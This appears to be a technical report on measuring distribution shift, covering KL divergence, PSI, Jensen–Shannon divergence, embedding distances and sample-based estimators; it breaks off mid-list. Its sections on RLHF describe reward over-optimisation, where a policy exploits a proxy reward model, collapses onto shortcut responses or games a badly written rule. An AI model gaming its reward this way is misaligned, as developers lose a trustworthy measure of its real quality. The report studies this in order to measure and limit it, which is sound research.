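# Measuring distribution shift: KL divergence, cosine similarity, nearest-neighbour distance, likelihood and perplexity

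## What distribution shift is and why it is measured by proxies

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine learning model's training data and the distribution of the data it is later used on. It arises in practice when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner or people start asking a chatbot about events that happened after its training. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that training and test examples come independently from one distribution, which would make accuracy on held-out examples a fair estimate of accuracy in use.

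The resulting errors are easy to miss because a model returns an answer for almost any input. In *data distribution shifts and monitoring*, Huyen (2022) retells an executive's story about a model that predicted how much of each grocery item his company would need the following week. The company was very happy with the model at first, but a year later the company's numbers were down and the model was consistently overestimating demand for some items. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton write in *Failing Loudly* (2019) that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently", and a measure of shift could warn of these failures.

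### Three kinds of shift

Each example has an input x and a correct answer y, called the label. The training distribution is P(x, y) and the test distribution is Q(x, y). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define shift in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* as any case in which these two joint distributions differ. A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x) = P(y)P(x | y), and in each standard kind of shift, one factor in one of these products changes while the other stays fixed. A spam filter, where x is a message and y is either "spam" or "wanted", can undergo all of these shifts.

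In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs (which statisticians call covariates) changes (Q(x) ≠ P(x)), but the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same (Q(y | x) = P(y | x)). Suppose the owner of the mailbox starts a new job, and invoices and meeting requests replace letters from friends. The same messages still count as spam, but the filter now has to sort types of message that were rare in its training data.

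**Label shift**, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in the proportions of the labels while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same: Q(y) ≠ P(y), but Q(x | y) = P(x | y). For example, the share of spam might rise from 20 to 60 percent after spammers get hold of the address. If the word "prize" occurs in 30 percent of spam and 5 percent of wanted mail, then before the change it occurs in 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10 percent of all messages, and 60 percent of the messages containing it are spam. Afterwards it occurs in 20 percent of messages, and 90 percent of those are spam. A label shift therefore normally changes both the overall distribution of inputs and the probability of each label given an input. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates it this way, with only P(x | y) unchanged.

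**Concept shift** is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. The input distribution stays the same, but Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). For example, someone who wanted a shop's weekly newsletter last year might mark it as spam this year, even though its style and contents are the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives other examples, including job titles, diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the regional names of soft drinks in the United States. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which every probability of a yes-or-no label flips from p to 1 − p. A spam filter that had classified 95 percent of messages correctly would then classify only 5 percent correctly. The measures in this report (KL divergence between inputs, distances between embeddings, likelihood and perplexity) use only the inputs,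 so a pure concept shift leaves them all unchanged.

These terms are not used consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other, including one that requires P(y | x) to change while the rest require it to stay the same. They themselves reserve covariate shift for problems where the input causes the label (a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud) and label shift for problems where the label causes the input (a disease produces symptoms). Wong (2022), in *Distribution shift*, classifies a change from 50% dogs and 50% cats to 90% dogs as covariate shift, although it fits the definition of label shift just as well. It is safer to check which factor an author holds fixed than to rely on the name.

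### Comparing datasets and scoring single inputs

Some measures compare a collection of test inputs with a collection of training inputs and return one number. Others return a number for a single input. People often call both "detecting distribution shift", but the two tasks can give opposite results on the same data.

After the label shift, no individual message looks strange to the spam filter, because spam and wanted mail both read as they did in training. Scoring messages one at a time therefore won't reveal the change, but comparing a thousand new messages with a thousand old ones would. Conversely, one letter in Icelandic may be very unusual for this mailbox even if the source of the mail hasn't changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction between detecting outliers and detecting out-of-distribution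 (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs that come from some other distribution. An outlier may come from a thinly populated region of the training distribution.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested dataset-level and single-image detectors on the same shift. They trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs, RESISC45, and took the shifted images from a separately gathered collection, UCMerced, keeping only the classes that the two share. At the dataset level, they applied statistical tests to windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. The tests generally caught a larger share of shifted windows as window size increased, although one test did well even at 16 images and another needed many more. For single images, they tried six scores, all of which separated the two collections only moderately, with an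 AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a single-input score works. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. Suppose four in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and three OOD inputs score 0.25, 0.4 and 0.6, where higher means more unusual. The OOD input at 0.25 outranks two of the in-distribution inputs, the one at 0.4 outranks three, and the one at 0.6 outranks all four. That makes 9 of the 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, an AUROC of 0.75, which is about what Almansour and Tonguz obtained. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score as less unusual than in-distribution ones.

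AUROC depends only on ranks, so it requires no threshold. An alarm does need one, and it can perform poorly even when the AUROC is respectable. With a threshold of 0.35 in the example, the alarm catches two of the three OOD inputs and goes off for one of the four ordinary ones. If only one input in a hundred is OOD, those rates imply that about one alarm in 38 is genuine. The AUROC can also change greatly if researchers pick a different OOD set.

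Dataset-level measures need their own baseline, because two samples can differ by chance even when there is no shift. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared samples of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. One of their measures was MAUVE, a similarity score between 0 and 1 that falls as two collections of text grow apart. Randomly chosen pairs of samples from the same pool scored 0.96 on average, so a score of roughly 0.96 indicates no shift in this data. Training prompts compared with prompts from later months scored 0.54, and prompts from different places scored 0.05.

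### How different the inputs are, and how much worse the model does

A practitioner usually wants to know whether the model still works, but most measures of shift describe how far the new inputs differ from the old. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton treat detecting a shift as a separate problem from assessing its "malignancy", meaning whether it harms the model's performance.

The aerial photographs show why the shift and the loss of accuracy have to be kept separate. Between RESISC45 and UCMerced, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, fell from 98.2 to 84.4 percent. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer, fell from 98.8 to 91.5 percent. Any measure computed from the photographs alone would be the same for both networks, although one lost about 14 points and the other about 7. The type of novelty matters too. Li and colleagues contrast changes that preserve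 the label, such as a cartoon of a cat in place of a photograph, with the arrival of new classes. A classifier that can output only "cat" or "dog" may label the cartoon correctly, but it has no correct label for an aeroplane. Only experiments can therefore establish how well a measured shift predicts lost accuracy.

### Why direct calculation fails

P(x) and Q(x) are unknown, so the difference between the input distributions can't be calculated directly and has to be estimated from samples. Samples are enough when the data is one-dimensional. For example, with a few thousand measurements of body temperature, two histograms give a good picture of the two distributions.

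The method fails for images and text because they have too many dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. A histogram that splits each number into just "high" and "low" has more than a billion cells after the first 30 numbers, and nearly all the cells of the full histogram will be empty however many photographs one collects. Similarly, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) allows about 10⁹⁴ passages of 20 tokens, so almost any new passage of that length, however ordinary, has a count of zero in the training data. Seegmiller and Preum say they use proxy measures because text has no known true distribution and is high-dimensional, sparse and dependent on context.

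Outsiders also lack the training data for most large language models, an obstacle that no statistical method removes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on five points about their data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether the description would allow someone else to replicate it. The average score was 15 percent. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored zero, while IBM met all five points.

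Recent laws do not change this much. California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" one. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the early disclosures vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Such a list may be of some use to a regulator, but nobody can use it to compute how far other data is from the training data.

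### Embeddings and generative models

Two kinds of neural network make the problem manageable. The first, an encoder, turns an input into an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Almansour and Tonguz, like many others, take the vector from the layer just before a classifier's final one. Training tends to give similar vectors to inputs that call for similar answers, so the distance between two vectors can serve as a proxy for how different the inputs are, and it takes little computation.

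An embedding keeps the information that was useful in training and may drop the rest. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The training had not required the model to distinguish dogs from cats, and their embeddings largely overlapped. A standard score, the distance from an embedding to the nearest class centre after adjusting for the spread of the data, reached an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A short distance in embedding space can therefore mean either that the input is familiar or that the encoder does not capture what is new about it.

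A generative model learns to produce data like its training data, and many such models also assign each input a probability p(x). The log-likelihood is the logarithm of p(x). A language model calculates p(x) for a passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If three successive tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the passage has probability 0.01 and log-likelihood ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6. For continuous data such as pixel values, p(x) is a density, which can exceed 1, so a log-likelihood can be positive and its value means little without a comparison. p(x) is attractive because it seems to supply the missing training density, P(x). But it is the model's approximation of P(x), and training constrains that approximation least where there were no training data, which is where a detector of unfamiliar inputs has to rely on it.

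The available proxies often depend on the system. Models that retrieve or write code do not output a fixed set of class probabilities, so *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses different signals for different programming tasks. These include nearest-neighbour distance for retrieval and the negative log-likelihood of the target code for generation. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) groups cosine similarity and nearest-neighbour distance as distance-based methods, and methods that flag inputs in regions of low probability as density-based. The main measures compare as follows.

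| Measure | What it needs | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Both densities, or samples of training and test data; for images and text usually an encoder as well | Datasets |
| Cosine similarity | An encoder and training data, or at least their average embedding | Single inputs, or datasets through their average embeddings |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | An encoder and the embeddings of the training data | Single inputs |
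| Log-likelihood | A generative model fitted to the training data; the data themselves are unnecessary afterwards | Single inputs |
| Likelihood ratio | Two generative models, one of them more general | Single inputs |
| Perplexity | A language model that reports token probabilities | Single texts, or datasets when pooled over many texts |

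## KL divergence: what it measures and what its two directions mean

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951. It is easiest to understand when both distributions are fully known. Suppose the owner of the mailbox in the spam example sorts incoming messages into three categories. During the filter's training, 70 percent were letters from friends, 25 percent newsletters and 5 percent work mail, so P = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). After the owner starts a new job, the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent, so Q = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30).

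### Entropy, cross-entropy and the likelihood identity

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p. An outcome that is certain has a surprise of zero, and less likely outcomes have higher surprise. Under P, a letter has a surprise of 0.36 nats and a piece of work mail has a surprise of 3.00 nats. The nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

Entropy is the average surprise of data for someone who knows the distribution they come from:

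H(Q) = −Σ Q(x) ln Q(x)

The new mail has an entropy of 1.09 nats, close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three categories. The old mail had an entropy of only 0.75 nats because most of it was letters.

Cross-entropy is the average surprise of the new mail for someone who still expects the old proportions:

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(x) ln P(x)

Here it is 1.46. KL divergence is the difference between the two:

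D(Q‖P) = H(Q, P) − H(Q) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)) = 1.46 − 1.09 = 0.37

So 1.09 nats of the surprise come from the variety of the new mail and would remain even with perfect knowledge of Q. The other 0.37 nats come from having the wrong expectations. Compressing the new mail with a code designed for the old mail would take about half a bit more per message than with a code designed for the new mail.

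KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. This follows from the inequality ln u ≤ u − 1, which holds for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Applying it with u = P/Q gives −D(Q‖P) = Σ Q ln(P/Q) ≤ Σ Q(P/Q − 1) ≤ 0.

Rearranging the definition gives an identity that matters for every likelihood-based measure of shift. The average log-likelihood of Q's data under P is

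Σ Q(x) ln P(x) = −D(Q‖P) − H(Q)

or −1.46 = −0.37 − 1.09 in the example. A generative model fitted to the training data supplies an estimate of the left-hand side only. A low average could therefore mean that the new data are far from the training data, or just that they are varied. The reverse can happen too. If every new message were a letter from a friend, the entropy would be zero and the average log-likelihood would be ln 0.70 = −0.36. That is higher than the −0.75 that the training data themselves receive, even though the distribution has changed a lot.

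### What each direction penalises

D(Q‖P) averages over the new data and D(P‖Q) averages over the old. The contributions of the three categories show how much the choice of direction matters. Entries are rounded, so a column may not add up exactly.

| Category | P | Q | Contribution to D(Q‖P) | Contribution to D(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters from friends | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Newsletters | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
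| Work mail | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.09 |
| Total | | | 0.37 | 0.26 |

Most of D(Q‖P) comes from work mail, which is common now and was rare in training. D(P‖Q) comes from the letters, which were common in training and are now scarcer. D(Q‖P) is usually more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and D(P‖Q) for checking whether new data still cover everything the old data did.

D(Q‖P) grows without limit as the training share of a category shrinks. If work mail had made up 1 percent of the training mail instead of 5, with letters making up the difference, D(Q‖P) would be 0.83. At 0.1 percent it would be 1.51, and at zero it would be infinite, because of the term 0.30 × ln(0.30/0). If P never produces work mail, one piece of it proves that the data do not come from P. D(P‖Q) stays finite, at 0.43, because it gives no weight to categories that P never produces.

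However, a moderate D(Q‖P) does not always mean that the inputs are unfamiliar. When every new message is a letter, D(Q‖P) is 0.36, almost the same as for the mailbox where 30 percent of messages are work mail. Yet the spam filter would probably cope well with the letters, which made up most of its training data. D(P‖Q) distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.26 for the mixed mailbox and infinite for the one with only letters.

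KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on direction. It also fails the triangle inequality, so the divergence from A to C can exceed the sum of the divergences from A to B and from B to C. A value of 0.37 does not translate directly into lost accuracy, but Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound, based on the divergence, on how much the probability of any event can have changed.

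### The population stability index and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Banks often add the two directions together and call the sum the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) ln(Q(x)/P(x)) = D(Q‖P) + D(P‖Q)

A bank may have to wait a year to find out how many new borrowers default. In the meantime, it can use the index to check whether its applicants still resemble the people whose records it used to build its credit-scoring model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reports a common rule of thumb that values below 0.1 indicate no substantial change, values from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change and higher values a substantial one. The mailbox's index of 0.62 is a substantial change by this rule. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, put the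 boundaries at 0.02 and 0.10 instead, so they would treat an index of 0.15 as a reason to recalibrate the model, although it is only a small change by the first rule.

Neither convention accounts for sample size or the number of groups, although chance alone produces larger values when samples are small or groups are many. Statistical significance is not a good substitute in large samples. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a customer base goes from 50 to 50.5 percent men, with 100,000 customers in each sample. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15 percent, which is strong evidence of a change, but the PSI is only 0.0001. The PSI also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Merging newsletters and work mail into one category would cut the mailbox's PSI from 0.62 to 0.38.

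The PSI becomes infinite when a category is missing from either dataset. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M gives positive probability to every outcome that either distribution can produce, so no term can be infinite. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when they don't overlap. Its square root is a true distance that obeys the triangle inequality. In the example, M = (0.55, 0.275, 0.175) and the divergence is 0.07. It would rise only to 0.13 if the training mail had contained no work mail. This stability makes the measure less sensitive, and Sudjianto and Burakov still prefer the PSI for monitoring because they consider missing a real change worse than a false alarm.

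### KL divergence as the speed of evidence

KL divergence also measures how much evidence each message gives, on average, about which distribution is producing the messages. An observer who knows both P and Q can compare how likely each message is under the two. A piece of work mail is 0.30/0.05 = 6 times as likely under Q as under P, a newsletter is 1.2 times as likely and a letter 0.57 times. If the messages are independent, the observer can multiply these ratios to get the total evidence, or add their logarithms. When the messages come from Q, the average logarithm per message is D(Q‖P).

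*Quantum Relative Entropy*, a set of lecture notes (Blue, 2024), gives the expected log ratio after n messages as nD(Q‖P) if Q is producing them and −nD(P‖Q) if P is. In the example, if Q is producing the messages, the expected evidence for a shift passes 100 to 1 after 13 of them. If nothing has changed, the expected evidence takes 18 messages to reach 100 to 1 in favour of P. The two directions differ because work mail is strong evidence for Q, while no category is equally strong evidence for P.

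No other fair way of scoring the evidence grows faster on average. Let M(x) be any non-negative score whose average under P is at most 1, like the payout of a one-unit bet that would not make money if P were true. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) contains a one-line proof that its average logarithm under Q cannot exceed D(Q‖P):

E_Q[ln M] − D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(M·P/Q)] ≤ ln E_Q[M·P/Q] = ln E_P[M] ≤ 0

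The bound holds with equality when M is the likelihood ratio Q/P, which *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) therefore calls log-optimal. By Markov's inequality, these scores also limit false alarms. If P is true, a rule that declares a shift when the score reaches 100 has at most a 1 percent chance of declaring one. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a sequential version, Ville's inequality, for observers who check after every message.

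All of this assumes that the observer knows P and Q, which someone monitoring a real system has to estimate from samples.

### A language model and its starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one common case in which nobody has to model the data. People compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. As the language model changes, its responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from. This is a distribution shift, with the starting model π₀ as P and the current model π as Q.

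Both language models assign a probability to every token, so one can estimate D(π‖π₀) by sampling responses from the current model π and computing ln π − ln π₀ for each token, given the tokens before it. If the current model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the starting model π₀ gave it 0.2, that token contributes ln 2.5 = 0.92. A token with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 contributes −0.29. The estimate is the sum of these terms over a response, averaged over many responses. The sum for a single response can be negative, though the true average cannot. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the per-token terms add up to the divergence between whole responses as long as later tokens count as much as earlier ones.

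Calculating KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, so *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) uses a Rao-Blackwellized estimate. This averages over the whole vocabulary at each position, which makes it less noisy than an estimate that uses only the sampled token. The extra computation is negligible because the models already produce all those probabilities.

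Developers usually subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, training the model to maximise the average of r(x, y) − βD(π‖π₀), where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x and β sets the strength of the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.5, for example, if one response scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e² ≈ 7.4 times what it was under the starting model. A smaller β allows a larger departure from the starting model. The penalty is meant to keep the model "near the region where the reward model was trained" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

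### Reward over-optimisation

The best-known measurements of what happens outside that region come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-era language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score as the KL divergence grew.

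The two optimisation methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The distribution of the kept responses has a KL divergence from the starting model of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

Under both methods the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √D(π‖π₀), the gold score relative to the starting model followed

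best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty strength above. The α term describes the initial gain and the β term describes the damage from over-optimisation. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Choosing from more than that would make the selected response worse on average. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They say the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

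They attribute the decline mainly to the reward model scoring inputs outside its training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation will push answers past the point where length helps. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly as the divergence grew. The size of the language model made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model and a 1.2-billion-parameter one reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

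For one reward model and one method of optimisation, KL divergence predicted the loss of quality well, but this relationship did not transfer between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two. A change in style that has no effect on quality can add a lot of KL, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score available at a given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their settings. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of them said they chose KL mostly because earlier work used it.

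Similar curves appear in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm may not mean much.

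### How much KL the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain where the square root comes from. In their model, the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the starting model chooses among responses without regard to reward. A new policy that stays within K nats of the starting model can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy within two nats of the starting model can therefore gain at most two standard deviations of reward, and one within eight nats can gain at most four.

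The preference data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and choosing any other response is a blind guess, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 ln(pM)), where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Under both limits, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K). A KL budget much larger than ln(pM) adds nothing and may do harm. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies increasing the budget by only about 0.7 nats.

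To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, √ln M rises by only 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, ln M 99.0 percent, √M 80.3 percent and M 57.1 percent. With noisy labels, ln M did slightly better than √ln M for this proxy, but √ln M did better in the experiments with larger proxies and noiseless labels. The evidence is strong for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker for its exact form. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of fixed samples, so a model in actual reinforcement learning may behave differently.

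### What the penalty leaves open

Other recent work has found that the KL penalty is a rather loose safeguard. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares using a weaker penalty to periodically resetting the reference model to the current model. In theory the two are equivalent, because k rounds of exact optimisation with penalty β, with a reset between rounds, produce the same model as a single round with β/k. In the experiments, the two methods reached similar proxy rewards, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward. The true reward evidently depends on the path training takes as well as on the objective.

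The direction of the divergence matters too. D(π‖π₀) heavily penalises responses that the starting model would rarely have given, but only lightly penalises dropping responses that it gave often. The mailbox with nothing but letters, for example, had a divergence of only 0.36. If a model keeps only a fraction s of what it used to produce, in the same proportions, the divergence is −ln s, so dropping 80 percent of its former output gives a divergence of only 1.6 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions in a phase of training where over-optimisation appears, and describes how a model can collapse onto a narrow set of "shortcut" responses without a high penalty. D(π₀‖π) is better at detecting this collapse.

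Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites work from 2025 that trained reasoning models without any KL term, including one group that saw no need to suppress large departures from the starting model if they improved reasoning. Part of this work used rule-based rewards, such as a check on the final answer. Because a fixed rule is not learned from data, it has no training distribution that the model's outputs could leave. This removes one of the main reasons for staying close to the starting model, although a model can still exploit a badly written rule. When the reward comes from a learned model, the same paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the model can follow a faulty reward but does not correct the fault.

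## Estimating a divergence from samples

In the mailbox example, the proportions were known. Usually an analyst has to estimate D(Q‖P) from two samples, such as a folder of old messages and a folder of new ones. Most methods estimate the ratio Q(x)/P(x) around each new input and then average its logarithm. Below, n is the number of new inputs and m is the number of training inputs.

### Histograms

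To estimate KL divergence for a single numerical feature, such as message length, the analyst divides its range into k bins, calculates the share of old inputs and the share of new inputs in each bin, and puts these shares into the formula. If the feature is categorical, such as message type (letter, newsletter or work mail), each category serves as a bin.

Empty bins are the most obvious problem. If 5 percent of the old mail was work mail, a random sample of 20 old messages has a 36 percent chance of containing none, which would make the estimate of D(Q‖P) infinite. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every count, but the estimate then depends on the constant. Suppose the sample holds 15 letters, 5 newsletters and no work mail, and take the new shares (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) as exact. Adding 0.5 to each old count gives a divergence of 0.58 and adding 0.01 gives 1.72, while the true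 value is 0.37.

Chance also inflates the estimate. Two samples from the same distribution have slightly different shares, and because KL divergence can't be negative, these errors don't average out to zero. When every bin holds plenty of inputs, the expected estimate with no shift at all is about

(k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

For three categories and 100 messages on each side, this is 0.02 nats, which is harmless. For 50 bins and the same number of messages, it is 0.49 nats, more than the real shift in the mailbox, although the formula is only a rough guide with two messages per bin.

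Using fewer bins causes the opposite error, because merging bins can lower the divergence but never raise it. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) bounds both errors for a summary of KL-type divergences. With n samples from each distribution, the sampling error is at most of order √(k/n) + k/n, and a well-chosen set of k bins adds an error of order 1/k. Setting √(k/n) equal to 1/k makes k proportional to the cube root of n, so eight times as much data justifies only twice as many bins. The bound leaves out constants, so it shows how k should grow with n but doesn't give the number of bins to use for a particular sample size.

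### Nearest neighbours

A grid of bins doesn't work with many features because nearly all of its cells are empty. Nearest-neighbour estimators instead use the spacing of the data, since an input's nearest neighbour is closer where inputs are dense.

For each new input xᵢ, let rₖ(xᵢ) be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new inputs, and sₖ(xᵢ) the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training inputs. (This k is a number of neighbours, not of bins.) The density of new inputs around xᵢ is roughly the fraction of them inside a ball of radius rₖ, divided by the ball's volume. In d dimensions that volume is proportional to rₖᵈ. The same reasoning with sₖ gives the density of training inputs. In the ratio of the two densities k and the constant in the volume cancel, which leaves

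D̂(Q‖P) = (d/n) Σᵢ ln(sₖ(xᵢ)/rₖ(xᵢ)) + ln(m/(n − 1))

Pérez-Cruz inverts the ratio of distances in the final formula of *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Estimation of Continuous Distributions* (2008), but his definitions of the two densities lead to the version above. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) gives the ratio correctly, with a slightly different correction for sample size. If the two samples are about the same size and the nearest training input is typically twice as far from a new input as the nearest other new input is, the estimate in two dimensions is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.4 nats.

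Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú (2009), in *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances*, proved that the bias and mean squared error of their nearest-neighbour estimator go to zero as the samples grow. This is a little surprising, because the density estimates inside it never become accurate. With k = 1, each uses a single neighbour however much data there is. Pérez-Cruz explains that the true density divided by its estimate behaves like a random draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the logarithm of such a draw averages about −0.58. This constant appears once for each density, with opposite signs, so it cancels.

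But it cancels only in the limit. If many new inputs lie where training data are sparse, their nearest training neighbours are too far away to indicate much about the local density. Pérez-Cruz compared a broad two-dimensional normal distribution with a narrower one lying mostly inside it. Averaging over the narrow distribution gave an estimate that converged quickly, because every point had a close neighbour from the broad one. Averaging over the broad distribution gave a strong bias that took many more samples to fade. Using ten neighbours instead of one slowed convergence in both directions. The estimator is therefore least reliable for inputs far from the training data, which are often the reason for measuring the shift.

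High dimension makes this worse because the formula multiplies the average log ratio by d. A 1 percent error in every distance ratio changes the estimate by 7.8 nats in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image of a handwritten digit. Exact duplicates are also a problem, since a distance of zero makes the logarithm infinite. In *Estimation of Information Theoretic Measures for Continuous Random Variables* (2008), Pérez-Cruz compared MNIST's threes with its twos. The estimate levelled off at around 260 nats, which he did not believe was the true divergence, but 20 images of each digit were enough to tell the two populations apart. He found that even estimates that never converge can be used to test whether two samples differ.

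### A classifier that tells the datasets apart

Another way to get the density ratio is to label the training inputs 0 and the new inputs 1, mix them, and train a classifier to predict the label. This is a domain classifier. If c(x) is the probability it gives that x is new, then for an ideal classifier the odds are

c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = (n/m) × Q(x)/P(x)

The average log-odds over new inputs, minus ln(n/m), therefore estimates D(Q‖P). With equal numbers of old and new messages, the ideal classifier for the mailbox gives work mail a 0.86 probability of being new, newsletters 0.55 and letters 0.36. The odds are 6, 1.2 and 0.57, the same ratios as in the previous section, and their logarithms average 0.37 over the new mail.

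A real classifier can give a wrong estimate for several reasons. If it memorises its training examples, it will seem to separate two samples from the same distribution, so one has to score it on held-out inputs. If it is too simple to detect a difference, it will usually underestimate the divergence. When the two datasets are easy to separate, the estimate depends on how confident the classifier became during training. Probabilities of 0.999 give log-odds of 6.9, while probabilities of 0.999999 give 13.8, so the estimated divergence doubles even though accuracy barely changes.

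*Distribution Shift*, a page in the documentation of the data-monitoring software DataEval, describes a version that avoids the last problem by reporting the classifier's AUROC instead of a divergence. But AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it can't distinguish a large shift from a much larger one.

### MAUVE and other clustering methods

Clustering brings histograms back, with bins that follow the data instead of a grid. MAUVE, the similarity score from the study of chatbot prompts, works this way. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to compare text written by language models with text written by people. The procedure is as follows:

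1. Sample texts from both collections and turn each into an embedding with a language model (GPT-2 Large in the original paper).
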